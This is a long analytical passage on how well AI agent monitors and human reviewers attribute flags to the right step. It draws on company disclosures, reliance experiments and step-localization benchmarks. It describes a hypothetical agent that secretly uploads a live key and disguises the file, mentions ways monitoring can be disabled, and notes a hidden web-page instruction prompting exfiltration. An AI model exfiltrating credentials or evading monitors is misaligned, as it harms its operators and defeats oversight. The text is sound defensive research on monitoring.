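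If the effect is real, it matters most for rationales that leave something out. A monitor might cite the upload at step 31 but mention only that the agent used an unapproved network tool. A reviewer who compares this rationale with the step will find it accurate, and may feel more certain without noticing the key. In follow-up sessions, programmers usually read the English first and then checked the code against it (31 of 50 cases), which would make it easy to overlook what the English omits. Experience did not predict accuracy in the main experiment, so a company should not assume that senior engineers would notice the omission.

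### Recommendations with quotations from court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that is a good model for a monitor that quotes its evidence. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default. Court attorneys in Los Angeles check whether the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements, spending about four minutes on a case file that averages about 55 pages. The tool uses GPT-4.1 to pull relevant quotations from the file, confirms that they occur there, and only then writes a recommendation on each requirement. It links to the quoted passages.

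In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. Those with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and 12.8 seconds (about a quarter) faster. Their confidence did not change significantly. Accuracy improved most where students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%.

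Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes. Students followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without the tool had judged correctly, but only in a few cases for each of the seven requirements.

The accuracy figures suggest that students also rejected a fair number of correct recommendations. Across 1,428 decisions, the tool was wrong on roughly 100 and the students who used it were wrong on roughly 90. If students corrected more than half of the tool's mistakes, at most about 50 of their errors came from following it. In the other 40 or so, the tool must have been right and the student's decision wrong. Some of these may be unfinished decisions, which the software marked as "satisfied" when time ran out. Even so, underreliance may have reduced the students' accuracy about as much as overreliance did.

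The results do not separate correct recommendations with a wrong reason from other correct recommendations. Most requirements consist of several smaller ones, and a case that fails any of them fails the whole requirement. A student who rejects a requirement because of the wrong smaller one is therefore still scored as correct. Students recorded a decision on every smaller requirement, so the researchers could still count such decisions, as Alberdi and colleagues counted women whom radiologists recalled for the wrong feature.

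The experiment also had no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so we cannot tell how much the quotations contributed. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students that provides limited evidence on this. AI highlighting of passages in legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

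The law students saved time and Tufano's developers did not, perhaps because the two groups had to check different things. A student can confirm the date of a payment by reading one quoted sentence, but a developer has to understand how the program works to know whether a comment about it is right. Flags probably require both kinds of check. A reviewer can tell at once from a quoted command that the agent uploaded a file, but may need to know the system well to see that the file contained a live key.

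### Security alerts and audits of AI agents

Security analysts do a job much like flag review, because software alerts them to possible attacks and they decide which alerts need action. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues report on a team of 11 analysts who received a model's verdicts on suspicious files, each with an explanation that ranked the features of the file that had most influenced the verdict. The analysts made little use of the explanations, and their decisions did not become more accurate.

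The layout may partly explain this, because the verdict appeared in the system where analysts did most of their work and the explanation did not. Analysts in *More Questions than Answers?* (2024), who used AI to classify source code, also found explanations of this type hard to interpret. The pilot with 11 analysts is indirect evidence because it compared decisions before and after analysts received explanations, not correct explanations with wrong ones. But it suggests that an explanation, right or wrong, will have little effect if reviewers have to leave their usual screen to read it.

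Analysts' stated attitudes suggest overreliance on AI. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 security staff and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?* (2025). Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. A complaint about step 12 that quotes the real deletion command could meet that standard. Overreliance was also a central concern among the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

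Analysts may not handle alerts the way they say they do in interviews, and neither study can show how they respond when an alert flags a real attack but explains it wrongly. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there is little research on how the design of trust signals affects analysts' decisions.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 participants tried to provoke failures in a real AI shopping assistant and reviewed its replies, with and without help from other AI models. These models suggested attacks, marked possible failures in the replies and drafted reports. With their help, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Participants often accepted the models' assessments and draft reports with little change.

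Those acceptance rates do not distinguish false alarms from drafts that misdescribe a real failure. If an auditor submits such a draft, the engineers who receive it may try to fix the wrong thing.

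## What companies report about flags and human review

These experiments only approximate the work of reviewers at AI companies, and outsiders know little about how well those reviewers do it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring. Both report more about how many flags people read than about how people interpret them.

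### How many flags people read

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 paper from the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. The first number comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the second comes from its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

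According to the September post, monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. At that rate, 100,000 flags a week would mean that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read between one in a million and one in two million of them. Both inputs are rounded, and they cover only the internal platform that Anthropic uses most.

Apollo Research estimates that 0.001% to 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding runs are escalated for review. It inferred this range from a March 2026 OpenAI post on how the company monitors its coding agents. The range is higher than Anthropic's share, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI's figure covers coding runs that were escalated and Anthropic's covers transcripts that people read.

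In an older report, from February 2026, Anthropic described about 10,000 flags a week from Claude Code, its coding agent. A researcher read about 20 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 500. Flags grew about tenfold within the year, while the number of transcripts people read grew two and a half times. Wider monitoring may explain part of the growth in flags, since the February system did not check every action. The researcher also read AI-written summaries of other flagged transcripts, and so knew something about more than 20 cases.

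A full-time reviewer who read 50 transcripts in a 40-hour week would have 48 minutes for each, so reviewers are not necessarily rushed. That might be enough time to get from step 12 to step 31 and see the stolen key. Limited review time matters mainly earlier, when software decides which 50 transcripts a person will see. A wrong reason may therefore do more damage during that selection than during the review.

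### Between the flag and the person

In Anthropic's February system, one AI model raised the flags and a second, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common kinds of false alarm. A tool then summarized the remaining transcripts. The researcher read the summaries and chose about 20 transcripts to read as well.

Such a filter is meant to remove false alarms like a complaint about deleted temporary files. It would drop the 50-step run if it evaluated only the complaint, but might keep it if it reassessed the whole transcript. Anthropic does not say which its filter does.

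The summary could also lead a researcher to discard a correct flag without seeing either the deletion that the monitor cited or the upload that mattered. A tool that summarizes the run around the deletion may give it most of the space and reduce the upload to "the agent then completed the move". A researcher with many such summaries to read would then have little reason to open this transcript.

A later review stage can make up for a first stage that flags transcripts for a poor reason. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan that Anthropic ran after several security incidents. It searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for review.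 The scan found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious.

The first stage passed transcripts on because they contained a web address, which is usually harmless. That did not matter as long as the second stage checked for the break-in and not just the address. But four known incidents are a small test, and they can't show how many unknown ones the scan missed.

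Even after review, a monitor's wrong reason can affect how seriously a company takes a case. Anthropic says it is more likely to assign a large team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. A stolen key might count as a major problem, while a deleted folder looks like a rare failure. Anthropic had not tested how well its follow-up investigations catch misbehavior, and it expected them to be less reliable when the evidence is subtle.

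A wrong reason can also delay the response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. If the monitor flags the 50-step run for the deletion instead of the upload, a stranger could have the key for days before anyone reads the flag, and the reviewer would then have to find the upload before knowing which key to cancel.

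OpenAI has disclosed an incident in which the response began much faster. Its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The paper does not explain the delay, so the incident is not evidence that a bad rationale slowed anyone down. It does show that a quick flag and prompt review are not enough to stop an agent quickly.

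### How carefully people look

The closest thing to an observation of people checking agents at work concerns command approval, a different kind of review. Claude Code usually asks the employee using it to approve a command before running it, unless the command is on that person's allowed list. In its February report, Anthropic judges this check to be weak. An agent could probably get a harmful command approved just by making it look relevant to the task. The company thinks people stop being careful because almost none of these approvals involve anything malicious. Most users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

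A researcher who reviews flags has more reason to be careful than an employee who wants to get on with a task, but the researcher sees very few real attacks. At the time of the report, neither the monitors nor the staff had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was most worried about. The report mentions lesser problems, which it describes as very rare, such as the model using login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

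If most flags are false alarms, a reviewer who opens step 12 and finds a routine deletion will see the false alarm that experience has taught them to expect. The experiments pointed to the same danger, and Anthropic's remarks on command approval add some support from real work with agents. But those remarks include no numbers, and the employees were judging commands alone, without a monitor's reasons.

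### What the companies test

Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, and the usual result is recall, the share of attacks that the monitor flags. In the February report, Anthropic gives recall for four sets of transcripts:

| Test transcripts | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in simulated runs | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
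| Attacks supplied by researchers working with Apollo Research | 46 | 98% |
| Real runs that staff edited by hand to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

A flag counts toward recall whatever reason the monitor gives. If the monitor had caught one of the 187 subtle attacks but cited a harmless deletion as the reason, the attack would still count toward the 91%. Anthropic also did not test the filter that came after the monitor, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes the August report's statement that the company "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review.

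OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. It is even weaker evidence of correct attribution, because a monitor could flag the same transcripts as the employees but give different reasons. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

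Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent runs to see what monitors at both companies miss. According to its paper, nobody has run, or at least published, a similar test of the people who review the flags. The most direct evidence of how reviewers handle a correct flag with a wrong reason is therefore missing, even though the companies have the reviewers, monitors and test transcripts to produce it.

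Outside reviewers have raised doubts about the monitoring itself. METR, an organization that assesses risks from AI models, read the unredacted misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Apollo Research's paper cites the same review for Anthropic's admission that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions to it.

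If an agent switches off its monitor, the monitor produces no flag, so correcting the monitor's reasons would not help. A company deciding what to work on has to weigh fixing bad rationales against closing gaps like this one.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A monitor could draw on more than the transcript, for example by using a tool that translates the agent's internal activity into text, which could help with attribution. If the tool translates the activity at step 31 as "this file contains a key", a reviewer has a reason to open that step even if the agent wrote nothing about it. But a wrong translation would be harder to catch than the complaint about step 12. A reviewer can open step 12 and see that the deletion was harmless, while the transcript may contain nothing that confirms or contradicts the translation. A company that shows these translations to reviewers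 should therefore probably also show the step at which the activity occurred, so that reviewers have at least an action to check.

### Which figures would reveal a wrong reason

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures about their monitoring. A wrong reason would affect some of them and not others.

| Figure | Effect of wrong reasons |
|---|---|
| Share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment | None |
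| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Falls if filters discard correct flags because of their reasons |
| Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Falls if reviewers dismiss correct flags, but not if they escalate a run for the wrong fault |
| Time between an attack and its detection | Rises if detection means that a person has confirmed the attack, but not if it means the monitor's flag |

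The second and third figures would be the most useful because they would show how many correct flags are lost between the monitor and the final decision. They would not show why a filter discards a correct flag, which may be because the rationale is wrong, the transcript is too long for the filter, or the attack is subtle. To separate these causes, a company would have to compare attacks that the monitor explained correctly with similar attacks that it explained badly.

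GovAI also asks companies to make their synthetic attacks resemble real ones, which is especially important for measuring how often a monitor gives the wrong reason for a correct flag. A short, artificial transcript with one obvious harmful action contains little else for the monitor to cite. A real run may contain dozens of deletions, odd commands and failed logins, any of which could end up in the rationale. Tests on artificial transcripts would therefore understate the losses from wrong reasons.

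None of the four figures would reveal a reviewer who escalates the 50-step run because of the deletion, but one of the measures proposed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* might. Apollo Research suggests planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people, much as American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. The paper describes the missed flaws in one place as those that "bypass" review and in another as those that nobody manages to "identify". A reviewer who escalates the run over the deletion has stopped the upload from bypassing review but has not identified it. The test would catch this error only if reviewers had to name the flaw they found.

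The paper's other measure for review is how long people take to review a flagged problem and adequately fix it. This would reveal the same error if the time were counted until somebody canceled the key. If counting stopped when the reviewer restored the folder and closed the case, the company would record a fast and successful response.

Neither GovAI nor Apollo Research asks companies to publish how often their monitors' rationales are correct, and Anthropic's February account of its monitoring doesn't include this figure. Companies could calculate it fairly easily for synthetic attacks, because the people who build the transcripts know which step contains the attack and could compare it with the step the monitor cites. Doing the same for real flags would take much longer, because someone would first have to establish what the agent did wrong, and people at Anthropic read only about 50 of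 these flagged transcripts a week.

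## Tests of whether monitors find the right step

Companies do not publish how often their monitors' reasons are correct, but researchers have built collections of runs in which someone has marked the faulty step. On these runs, language models are often much better at detecting that something went wrong than at finding where. However, most of the collections contain mistakes rather than misbehavior, and researchers often tell the model in advance that the run failed, which a monitor would also have to detect.

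### Tests that score only the verdict

*AutoMonitor-Bench* tests monitors on misbehavior but ignores location. It contains 3,010 samples of model output, and each of the 1,505 bad ones has a harmless counterpart. In some bad samples, a model writes insecure code. In others, its reasoning bends toward an answer that leaked into the prompt, or it invents academic references after reading that nobody will check them. The researchers ran 22 models as monitors and calculated two figures for each:

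miss rate = bad samples the monitor passed as harmless ÷ all bad samples

false alarm rate = harmless samples the monitor flagged ÷ all harmless samples

Miss rates ranged from less than 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54).

The researchers left out location to avoid ambiguous labels. This concern is reasonable because people may disagree about which sentence is the first bad one when a model's reasoning drifts toward a leaked answer over several paragraphs.

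In one version of the test, monitors had to quote evidence for each flag, but the scores did not depend on whether the quotation showed the misbehavior. Asking for quotations made monitors miss fewer violations of safety rules and permissions but raise many more false alarms, perhaps because suspicious-looking text was easy to quote. It made little difference on reasoning swayed by hints, probably because there was often no single passage to quote. A company that starts asking its monitor for quotations should therefore measure the monitor's false alarm rate again.

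The researchers also trained a small model to recognize insecure code. On new samples of the same type, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero and its false alarm rate from 29% to 3%. But on code that gamed an evaluation, its miss rate rose from 49% to 86%. An excellent detection score in one category did not mean that the model could recognize bad code in general, and no one could tell from the score what it was reacting to.

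*ATBench* (2026) provides only part of what is needed to score a monitor's reasons. It labels each run safe or unsafe and labels the kind of problem in each unsafe run, but not the step where the problem occurs. If a monitor flagged the 50-step run for a careless deletion, these labels would show that its reason was wrong. They would not reveal the error if it reported a leaked key but cited step 12.

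### Finding the step in a run that failed

Research on finding the faulty step comes mostly from debugging, where a developer knows a task failed and wants to find the step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, people labeled the responsible agent and the earliest step that introduced the error that caused the failure. Models found the step more often when they read the run piece by piece than all at once, apparently because they had trouble retrieving details from a long text.

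In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared newer methods on Who&When and two other collections. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named the exact step. GPT-4o is a model from 2024. ErrorProbe adds a stage that verifies the first diagnosis, and SOAP is the researchers' own method.

| Failed runs | GPT-4o, whole run at once | GPT-4o with ErrorProbe | SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B |
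|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated (126) | 14.8% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted (58) | 6.9% | 21.8% | 34.5% |
| Correct-Error (2,226) | 28.4% | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent (85) | 16.3% | 27.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One (91) | 5.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% |

Each score comes from half the runs in the set, so 34.5% on the hand-crafted runs is about 10 of 29 runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on the 126 algorithm-generated runs. Its best method named the right step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for random guessing.

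SOAP starts from a language model's internal representation of each step. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so a step looks suspicious if it fits poorly with selected patterns from a pool of other failed runs. SOAP then adds evidence from later steps:

final score of a step = its own score + γ × weighted average of the later steps' scores

The weights reflect how much the model attends to the step when it processes each later step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. SOAP calculates these scores without labeled steps, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

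The second term corrects for a common mistake, which they call downstream contamination. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link early on, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent many steps trying to recover. The recovery attempts look worse than the click, so a method that scores each step separately tends to blame a recovery attempt instead.

Stealing a key may cause no later errors that a method could trace back. After the upload at step 31, the agent finishes moving the build scripts and every later step looks normal. Methods designed for failures could therefore do worse on misbehavior. They could also do better in some cases, because uploading a file to an outside server may stand out more than a wrong click.

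The methods in the table also had an advantage, because every run was known to have failed. A method that always names the most suspicious step will never miss a bad run, but it will also name a step in every harmless one. Monitors at Anthropic flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so deciding whether to name a step at all is a large part of their task.

### Planted errors and exact matches

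Labeling real failures is slow, so some researchers plant errors in runs instead, but tests on planted errors may overstate how well a method finds real ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns from labeled runs which wording marks a faulty step. The program named the exact step 88.5% of the time on Who&When Pro, a set of 6,257 runs with planted errors, but only 27.1% and 37.5% of the time on two sets of natural failures.

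Shorter runs explain part of this difference. The runs with planted errors have about six steps each, so random guessing is right 31% of the time, compared with 9% and 12% on the natural failures. That could account for about 20 points of the 51- to 61-point gap. The program also had far fewer natural failures to learn from. But Qwen2.5-14B, a language model not trained on any of these sets, showed a similar drop, from 62% on planted errors to 24% and 18% on natural ones.

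Planted errors may also be easier to find because they leave traces that real errors do not. The program still found 87% of the planted errors after the researchers removed the task description and masked the content words, so it needed little information about what the agent was doing. On runs from agent frameworks absent from its training data, it was right 49% of the time, which is no better than always picking the last step.

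Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem when they planted faults in real runs by changing which earlier event a step depended on. A simple check for signs of editing found every altered step in one set, so they do not treat scores on their planted faults as evidence of how well a method works. A company that measures attribution on synthetic attacks should run a similar check, because its scores may only measure how well the monitor recognizes edited transcripts.

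For natural failures, requiring the exact step may be too strict. *AgentAtlas* (2026) reports that models came within one step of the labeled step much more often than they named it exactly. Some models may have cited the result that revealed the error, while the label marked the decision that caused it. A reviewer who opened either step would probably see both.

A short list of likely steps would also help. On the algorithm-generated Who&When runs, Duan and colleagues' method ranked the labeled step first 37.5% of the time and in the top three 77.8% of the time. Those runs average only about nine steps, so three guesses cover about a third of a run, compared with 6% of a 50-step run.

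### The right step with the wrong fault

A monitor can cite the right step and still misdescribe what happened there. Duan and colleagues measured this on the planted errors by requiring a method to name the responsible agent, the step and which of 14 kinds of error occurred. Their program got all three right in 63.7% of runs, averaged over eight agent frameworks. It found the right step in 88.5% of runs, so in about 25% of runs it named the right step but the wrong agent or kind of error.

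Qwen2.5-14B did much worse. It found the step in 62.3% of runs but got all three parts right in only 15.9%, so about three quarters of its correct steps came with some other mistake. This probably exaggerates how badly the model understood the errors. Its prompt listed the kinds of error, but it had seen no labeled examples and may have distinguished similar kinds differently from the benchmark. It is also a small model, and a company's monitor may be much more capable. Still, the result shows that testing location alone can miss many wrong explanations.

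Duan and colleagues' program classified errors more accurately when it read less text. It got all three parts of the classification right in 77.5% of runs when it read only the selected step, and in 69.3% when it read the whole run, counting every run equally. The selected step was the same in both cases. A monitor might likewise explain its flags better if it first chose a step and then described only that step. But a monitor that chose step 12 would then describe the deletion and never return to the upload.

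### From a harmful act back to its cause

A reviewer who has found the upload may still need to know why the agent uploaded the key. If a web page contained a hidden instruction to do so, other agents may have read the same page. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for finding such causes on 1,351 runs, 532 of which contain an unsafe action. Language models helped produce the labels, and people reviewed them.

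The researchers specify the action, and the method has to rank everything that came before it by how much it contributed. They tried two simple methods that use a language model to estimate how likely the action was. One reveals the run part by part and picks out the part that makes the action most likely. It ranked the labeled cause of an unsafe action first in 34% of cases. The other removes one part at a time and picks out the removal that makes the action least likely. It succeeded in about 60% of cases on the two sources that supplied most of the unsafe runs.

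The order reversed when the agent was doing its assigned task. Revealing the run part by part found the cause 62% of the time, and removing parts found it 37% of the time. A company could not assume that a method that works well on ordinary actions will also explain harmful ones. Because the method starts with the harmful action, these scores don't measure whether it could have found the upload at step 31.

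### Detecting and locating in one test

Researchers would have to score failure detection and step location on the same runs to learn how often a correct flag cites the wrong step. CatchBench covers both tasks, but on different runs. For detection, the best method on 376 coding runs gave a random failed run a worse score than a random successful one 85% of the time. On another 660 runs, the best figure was 66.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The 45.2% for location comes from Who&When, in which every run failed. The gap between the detection and location figures could reflect the difficulty of the runs as much as the difference between the tasks.

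*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a monitor's whole job. It contains 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, of which 430 are unsafe. In the unsafe runs, an agent does something harmful without an attacker, such as sending private notes to the wrong contact while rescheduling a meeting. Bugs with no serious consequences do not count. The model being tested has to decide whether each run is unsafe, list the risky steps and name the kind of fault at each one.

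On the synthetic runs, which make up most of the set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 for its verdicts. It scored 45.9 for steps when choosing among five broad kinds of fault, and 36.1 when choosing among twelve narrower ones. No model reached 37 for steps with the twelve narrower kinds.

The score for steps, called F1, combines the share of cited steps that are right with the share of risky steps that the model cites. Unsafe runs contain more than two risky steps on average. If a run has two and the model correctly cites just one, it scores 67 for that run, although a reviewer who opened the cited step would find a real fault. A model can also lose points for choosing the wrong kind of fault at the right step. These scores therefore do not mean that more than half of the model's correct flags cited the wrong step.

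In other ways, the scoring is lenient. A cited step counts as right if it is within three steps of a labeled one, and this seven-step window covers more than a quarter of an average run. From 1,147 candidate runs, the researchers also kept only those that all three reviewers accepted, which removed many of the ambiguous cases that a real monitor would have to judge. The results are good evidence that models are much worse at finding and explaining harmful steps than at judging whole runs, but the results do not show how often a correct flag would mislead a reviewer.

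The cases in HINTBench also concern accidents. An agent that sends notes to the wrong person doesn't try to hide it, but one stealing a key might name the file "build-cache" or bury the upload in a long script. Such a step could be harder for a monitor to locate than any in HINTBench.

### Errors in reasoning

One test of whether monitors find the right step produced much higher scores. In *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a monitor reads another model's reasoning one step at a time and stops the reasoning at the first error. The errors include ordinary math mistakes and errors that attackers caused, for example by trapping the model in a loop. The main score, position accuracy, is the share of faulty chains of reasoning in which the monitor picks the first faulty step.

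With Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor, position accuracy was 87.1% on 450 faulty chains, with only about two false alarms on 193 correct ones. The monitor was not told which chains were faulty, so this is a stricter test than naming a step in a run known to have failed.

The high score may be partly due to the test material, because a monitor can check a calculation by redoing the sum. To see that the upload at step 31 was harmful, a monitor has to know what the file contained and who could read the server. Accuracy was 42% when the model had ignored a condition in the question, an error that may leave no false statement to find. An agent that skips a required approval presents the same difficulty.

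The monitor did much better when its prompt described nine kinds of error. Without that list, position accuracy fell to 63.1%, and the share of reasoning loops in which the monitor found the first faulty step fell from 94% to 2%. The false alarm rate did not change. A company might improve its monitor's reasons by describing the kinds of misbehavior the monitor should look for. The benefit could be smaller in practice, since the researchers used the same nine kinds to label the test.

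Position accuracy combines two failures that matter differently to a reviewer, raising no alarm and flagging the wrong step. The published figures do not separate the two in the other 12.9% of faulty chains, so they do not show how often a correct alarm was in the wrong place. They also do not depend on the kind of error the monitor named.

### Alarms at the wrong moment

*HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes missed errors from misplaced alarms. Each monitor reads a written list of a simulated person's actions, one step at a time, as the person carries out a household task such as making coffee. The monitor has to raise an alarm when something goes wrong, for example when the person uses a fork instead of a spoon or does things in the wrong order. It does not know in advance whether an error will occur.

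The researchers call the first alarm on target if it comes at the step where the error becomes visible. The best language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were on target in 42% to 50% of faulty episodes, compared with 73% for people. There were only 26 faulty episodes, so this is 11 to 13 episodes for the models and 19 for people. The models also raised an alarm in 30% to 77% of the correct episodes, compared with 17% for people. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

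A simpler program in the same study detected most faulty episodes but rarely located the mistake. It works out a plan for the task and raises an alarm when the person's actions depart from it. On a larger set of 175 faulty episodes, it raised an alarm in 90%, but the first alarm was on target in only 5%. In 75% of the episodes, the first alarm came before the person had made any mistake. The program also raised false alarms in 62% of correct episodes, because people can make coffee correctly without following the shortest plan.

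If a researcher counts only which episodes set off an alarm, an early alarm in a faulty episode looks like a success even though it is a false alarm. In the extreme case, a monitor that guessed at random raised an alarm in every faulty episode but was on target in only 5% of them. Similar luck could raise the detection score of a transcript monitor that reacts to deleted files.

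## Ways to measure attribution

A detection score gives full credit to a correct flag even when the reason is wrong. *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* recounts that radiology researchers described the same flaw in their own scores in the 1970s. They have since developed scores that take location into account, which an evaluator can apply to transcripts by treating each step as a location in an image.

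### Curves with and without location

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more bad runs but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold by plotting the true positive rate (the share of bad runs that the monitor flags) against the false alarm rate. The area under the curve sums up performance in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, as Lin and Gifford (2026) explain in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*.

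Location has no effect on an ROC curve. If a monitor gives the 50-step run a score of 85, the curve is the same whether the deletion or the upload raised the score. According to *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, ignoring location makes it harder to tell experts from non-experts, because correct verdicts count equally whether or not the reader found the cancer. Researchers therefore need more readers and cases to detect a real difference. An evaluator comparing two monitors would need more bad transcripts for the same reason.

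The localization ROC curve keeps the horizontal axis but changes the vertical one:

correct localization rate = bad runs flagged with the right place cited ÷ all bad runs

In such a study, a reader rates the whole image and then marks the single most suspicious place, even if nothing looks suspicious. A program can do the same by scoring every place, as in *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction Methods for Photoacoustic Computed Tomography* (2026). The highest score becomes the score for the image, and its location becomes the answer. A monitor could likewise score each of the 50 steps and cite the highest-scoring one.

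An ordinary ROC curve always reaches the top of the graph because a low enough threshold flags everything, but a localization ROC curve may end lower. *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm* (2021) points out that in some scans the most suspicious mark is not on a tumor, and no threshold can correct that. The height at which the curve ends therefore shows how often a monitor would cite the right step if it flagged every bad run.

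One citation per run is enough for the stolen key, but not for a run in which the agent also switches off a log and deletes a backup. The free-response ROC curve (FROC) allows any number of marks, each with its own rating. For transcripts, its two axes would be:

faults found = faults with a correct mark ÷ all faults

false marks per run = marks on harmless steps ÷ all runs

Suppose 10 runs contain a total of 12 faults. At a given threshold, the monitor correctly marks nine of the faults but also marks 15 harmless steps. It has found 75% of the faults, with an average of 1.5 false marks per run.

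The number of false marks per run has no upper limit, so the area under the whole curve is hard to interpret. One solution is to measure the share of faults found at a few preset numbers of false marks per run and average the results. *Dataset and Benchmark for Enhancing Critical Retained Foreign Object Detection* (2025) does this for objects left inside patients, and also reports the ordinary ROC area for whole images. A test of monitors could use the same two scores.

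Another solution is the alternative FROC curve, whose horizontal axis is the share of harmless cases with at least one mark. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, give a formula for the area under this curve. Applied to a random fault and a random harmless run, it amounts to:

area = chance that the fault gets a higher rating than anything in the harmless run + ½ × chance that the monitor marks neither

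This version ignores false marks in bad runs, which is a serious gap when the goal is to catch monitors that flag for the wrong reason. A monitor with high confidence that a run is bad could cite the upload and 40 harmless steps without losing any points. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the colon on CT scans, describes a variant that would suit monitors better because it counts false marks on every case.

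If every fault has equal weight, a run with ten faults counts ten times as much as a run with one. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* uses weights that add up to one for each patient, so each nodule in a patient with ten counts for a tenth. An evaluator of monitors could do the same for each run, and could also give more weight to the worst fault, so that finding the stolen key counts for more than finding the deleted backup.

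### Monitors A and B

Suppose an evaluator tests two monitors on 100 bad transcripts, each with one faulty step, and on a set of harmless ones. The evaluator adjusts the thresholds so that both monitors have the same false alarm rate. Monitor A flags 90 of the bad transcripts and cites the faulty step in 50 of those. Monitor B flags 80 and cites the faulty step in 72 of those.

| Score | Monitor A | Monitor B |
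|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Bad runs flagged with the right place | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Share of correct flags with the right place | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Monitor A is better at detection, but monitor B more often both flags correctly and identifies the correct place. These figures are single points on each monitor's ROC and localization ROC curves, so the monitors could rank differently at another false alarm rate.

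The last row of the table can mislead if an evaluator reports it alone. A monitor that flagged only the most obvious theft, and located it, would score 1.0 while missing 99 bad runs. The middle row avoids this problem but combines two kinds of failure, missed runs and mislocated ones. Monitor A's 50 failures were 10 missed runs and 40 mislocated ones, while Monitor B's 28 were 20 missed and 8 mislocated.

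*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) counts early flags, late flags and missed errors separately. Eight language models acted as monitors and checked 237 physics solutions written in numbered steps by three models, one of which was also a monitor. On the 107 solutions with an error, monitors without access to the correct answer flagged the first false step 26% of the time, an earlier step 15% of the time and a later step 21% of the time, and they missed the error 38% of the time. So when they correctly flagged a solution as flawed, they named the wrong step about 58% of the time.

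That is a direct count of right verdicts with wrong locations, though in physics rather than agents' work. It is strict, because a flag one step away from the label counts as wrong.

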